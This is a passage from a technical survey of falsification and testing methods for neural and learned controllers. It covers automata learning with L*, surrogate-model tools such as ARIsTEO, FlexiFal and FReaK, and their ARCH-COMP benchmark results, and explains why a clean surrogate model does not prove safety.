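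L* doesn't have to visit every cell, because it merges histories that lead to the same later outputs. The machines in Waga's experiments had between 20 and about 1,900 states on average, depending on the requirements. But a learner that has visited only a small fraction of the cells can easily merge histories that lead to different later outputs.

Wide bands can also violate L*'s assumption that the same input sequence always gives the same output. If "obstacle at 70 to 80 m" is one input, the invented braking network may crash from 71 m but stop safely from 79 m, so the same input gives two different outputs. FalCAuN avoids this by giving each input a single concrete value, but it can then miss the fault between 70 and 72 m, just as Modbat would.

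Narrower spacing would catch this fault. Starting distances 2 m apart and speeds 0.3 m/s apart give 21 × 51 = 1,071 combinations, and at least one of them must lie in the faulty region. Running them all takes about nine hours at 30 seconds each. But the tester would have to know the size of the faulty region in advance, and the approach quickly becomes impractical with more variables.

### Testing agents without learning an automaton

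An automaton learned from one reinforcement-learning agent could also help test another. If a path through the automaton leads to a failure, the tester can recreate the situation and see whether the second agent handles it better. Cells with many different outcomes would make this unreliable, for the same reason that they cause problems for L*.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gets some of the same benefits by searching the task directly. It uses depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as possible and backtracks at dead ends. The search produces a reference solution and a set of boundary states, near which situations are safety-critical. The tester places the agent in these situations to see whether it can avoid failure. To test performance, the framework mutates the reference solution into a varied set of high-reward runs.

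This approach needs no substitute, so it can't produce false counterexamples through modelling errors. But it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and the number of action sequences can grow as quickly as the number of cells.

### The roadmap by Zheng and colleagues

Zheng and colleagues propose automata learning as a way to bring model-based testing to learned systems. Their plan has three stages, of which they report results only for the first:

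| Stage | What they propose | What they had built |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Language models turn rules, sensor data and accident records into tests | The generator for traffic-rule scenarios, and a trial on one accident image |
| Model learning | L* sends queries to a simulator, and a SAT solver checks the model against the results | No results reported |
| Model-based testing | A fuzzer uses messages between software components to steer runs towards breaking an STL requirement | No results reported |

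In the second stage, L* would use a simulator such as CARLA for driving or AirSim for drones. The scenarios from the first stage would provide both acceptable and faulty runs. Each result would become a logical constraint on the automaton, and the SAT solver would check these constraints for contradictions. In the alarm example, the alarm is off at the start and on after nn, which rules out a one-state automaton. The other results also rule out a two-state automaton.

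The equivalence query remains the hardest part of the plan. Zheng and colleagues want to send it to the simulator, but a simulator can only run individual scenarios. They hope the language model's unusual scenarios will expose differences between the automaton and the system. This could work better than random sequences, but they don't test it. FalCAuN's guided search is an existing alternative, but it needs an STL requirement before learning starts, whereas the roadmap expects to derive requirements from data.

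Zheng and colleagues also point out that L* takes polynomial time, while learning the smallest automaton from a fixed set of recordings is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known for it. L* has this advantage only if its equivalence queries are answered correctly. Even then, it can be impractical if the automaton has millions of states.

The third stage would work much like LTL-Fuzzer, moving through an automaton step by step towards a violation, but it would use an STL requirement and take its events from messages instead of code locations. Zheng and colleagues expect to use timed automata, but the original L* learns automata without clocks. They would have to add a method for learning the time limits, or treat each short time step as a separate input and accept a much larger model.

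Later tools cover parts of the plan. LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, and GLLMPro, a new entry in ARCH-COMP 2026, both use a language model to generate tests and STL robustness as feedback. Neither learns an automaton, so they skip the stage that was supposed to provide the formal assurance. FalCAuN learns an automaton but doesn't use a language model. These tools therefore don't show how well the three stages would work together.

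### Numerical substitutes

ARIsTEO, FlexiFal and FReaK fit a numerical model to simulator runs, so they don't have to divide signals into bands. Each tool searches its model for an input that causes a failure, then runs that input on the real system. If the real system doesn't fail, the tool improves the model and tries again. The three tools differ mainly in the kind of model they use.

ARIsTEO is intended for systems that take hours to simulate. In the competition, it used an ARX model, which predicts the next output from recent outputs and inputs:

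$$y_t = a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + b_1 u_{t-k} + b_2 u_{t-k-1}.$$

Here $y$ is the output, $u$ is the input and $k$ is a delay. ARIsTEO fits the constants to a single run, then searches the model with S-TaLiRo. Each search takes little compute, but a linear formula can't represent a controller that suddenly changes its behaviour.

FlexiFal can use a neural network or a decision tree as its substitute model, and used the tree in the competition. The tree predicts a test's robustness through a series of yes-or-no conditions. For the braking controller, it might predict −0.4 for tests with a speed above 18 m/s and a distance below 45 m. FlexiFal would then try tests that meet both conditions. If no part of the tree predicts a violation, FlexiFal tries tests from the part with the lowest predicted robustness.

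The tree must be trained on a set of simulations before it can predict anything, and those simulations count towards the total. On AT53, a requirement that the transmission stay in third gear for a minimum time, random sampling with the prescribed signal format needed 1.5 simulations on average and FlexiFal needed 75. On AFC33, a fuel-control requirement, FlexiFal found a violation in all ten runs after 170 simulations, while random sampling never found one. A substitute is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when failures are rare, and the same applies to running random seeds for a fuzzer.

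### How FReaK solves for the worst run

FReaK's substitute is linear too, but it describes the system with additional quantities. Suppose a car's speed $v$ falls by 10% at each step and its brake temperature $T$ rises by $c v^2$. The temperature equation isn't linear in $v$ and $T$. However, $v^2$ itself shrinks to 81% at each step, so adding it as a third quantity makes the whole system linear:

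$$\begin{pmatrix} v \\ T \\ v^2 \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & c \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} v \\ T \\ v^2 \end{pmatrix}_{t}.$$

This is the idea behind Koopman linearisation. For most systems, no short list of extra quantities makes the equations exactly linear, so FReaK fits an approximate linear model with at most 20 of these quantities. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al., 2025) describes the remaining steps. FReaK calculates the set of states that the linear model can reach. It then combines this set with the STL requirement in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver returns the run with the lowest robustness in the substitute model, so FReaK doesn't need to search by trial and error.

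The table compares FReaK with ARIsTEO and random sampling on the neural benchmarks, in the version where participants choose the signal format. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those runs in brackets.

| Requirement | Random sampling | ARIsTEO (2025) | FReaK (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN (the magnet returns to its position in time) | 10 (38.6) | 4 (49.8) | 10 (2.0) |
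| NNβ (the same, with a wider tolerance) | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.9) |
| NNx (the magnet rises, then settles) | 0 | 0 | 10 (192.3) |
| SC (condenser pressure stays within limits) | 0 | 0 | 10 (45.1) |

The zeros for random sampling come from the 2026 competition. Khandait et al. say that nobody ran random sampling on NNβ, NNx, SC or the F-16 benchmark with this signal format in 2025. The zeros that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list for 2025 therefore represent missing data, and the F-16 zero is not evidence that random sampling fails on that benchmark.

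FReaK's results are the strongest evidence that a substitute can work on neural controllers. On NN, it typically needed one simulation to build its model and a second to violate the requirement. ARIsTEO did worse than random sampling on the same requirement, so the choice of substitute matters a lot. ARIsTEO's result also depended on the signal format. With the prescribed format, it succeeded in all ten runs on NN and needed 96.0 simulations on average, compared with 277.2 for random sampling.

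The prescribed format made FReaK's task harder on two of the magnet requirements. FReaK still succeeded in every run, but needed on average 37.2 simulations for NN, 534.0 for NNβ and 165.3 for NNx. In 2026, GLLMPro used the same format and found a violation of NNβ in all ten runs, after 170.1 simulations on average, without learning a substitute. LLM-Falsifier violated NNx with its first test, but used the other format. FReaK is therefore not always the most efficient choice, even for requirements where it always succeeds.

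Neural controllers also seem to have been harder for FReaK than most conventional systems. When participants chose the signal, it needed fewer than ten simulations for 14 of 17 conventional requirements but for only one of the four neural ones. The other three conventional requirements all concerned the five cars following one another, and one of them took 176.7 simulations. Again, the comparison includes only two neural networks.

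FReaK didn't enter the 2026 competition, so it has no second set of results. The simulation counts leave out the time it takes to fit the model and solve the optimisation problem, which matters most when the simulator is fast.

### Why a clean substitute doesn't prove safety

If a model checker or solver finds no failure in the substitute, the result says something about the real controller only if the two are close enough. Suppose the robustness of every test $x$ on the substitute is within $\varepsilon$ of its robustness on the real system:

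$$|\rho_{\text{real}}(x) - \rho_{\text{sub}}(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x.$$

If the lowest robustness on the substitute is greater than $\varepsilon$, the real system can't violate the requirement. For example, a lowest margin of 2 m on the substitute would be enough if its predictions were never wrong by more than 0.5 m. But testers can measure the error only on the tests they run. The invented braking fault affects one test in a thousand, so 300 random training runs have a 74% chance of missing it. A substitute fitted to runs that miss the fault could be accurate on all of them and still predict a comfortable stop from 71 m.

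If the tester knows the maximum number of states in the real system, conformance tests can prove that a learned automaton is correct. To allow for $k$ more states than the learned automaton has, the standard method tries every input sequence of length up to $k$ from each state. With four inputs and ten extra states, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences of length ten. At 30 seconds each, running those from a single state would take about a year. A system with continuous variables usually has no known maximum, so Waga uses FalCAuN only for testing.

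A substitute model can also miss failures if its time steps are too long. FReaK normally sets the time step to the spacing of the control points, so a 100-second run with ten control points has 10-second steps. For the fuel controller, 5-second steps were too coarse, so FReaK used 1-second steps instead. In the braking example, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 75 m in 5 seconds, so a model with 5-second steps could miss the whole approach to the obstacle.

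Some tools estimate how much of the input range fails. Part-X, another ARCH-COMP entry, divides the range into regions and fits a statistical model to the robustness in each. On SC, with the participants' choice of signal, it found no violation in ten runs, and its 95% confidence interval for the failing share rounded to zero at both ends. FReaK found violations of the same requirement in every run. The failing share may be tiny, or the two tools may have searched different sets of signals. For CCx, a requirement on the gaps between cars, Part-X found violations in nine of ten runs but still reported an upper limit of zero for the failing share.
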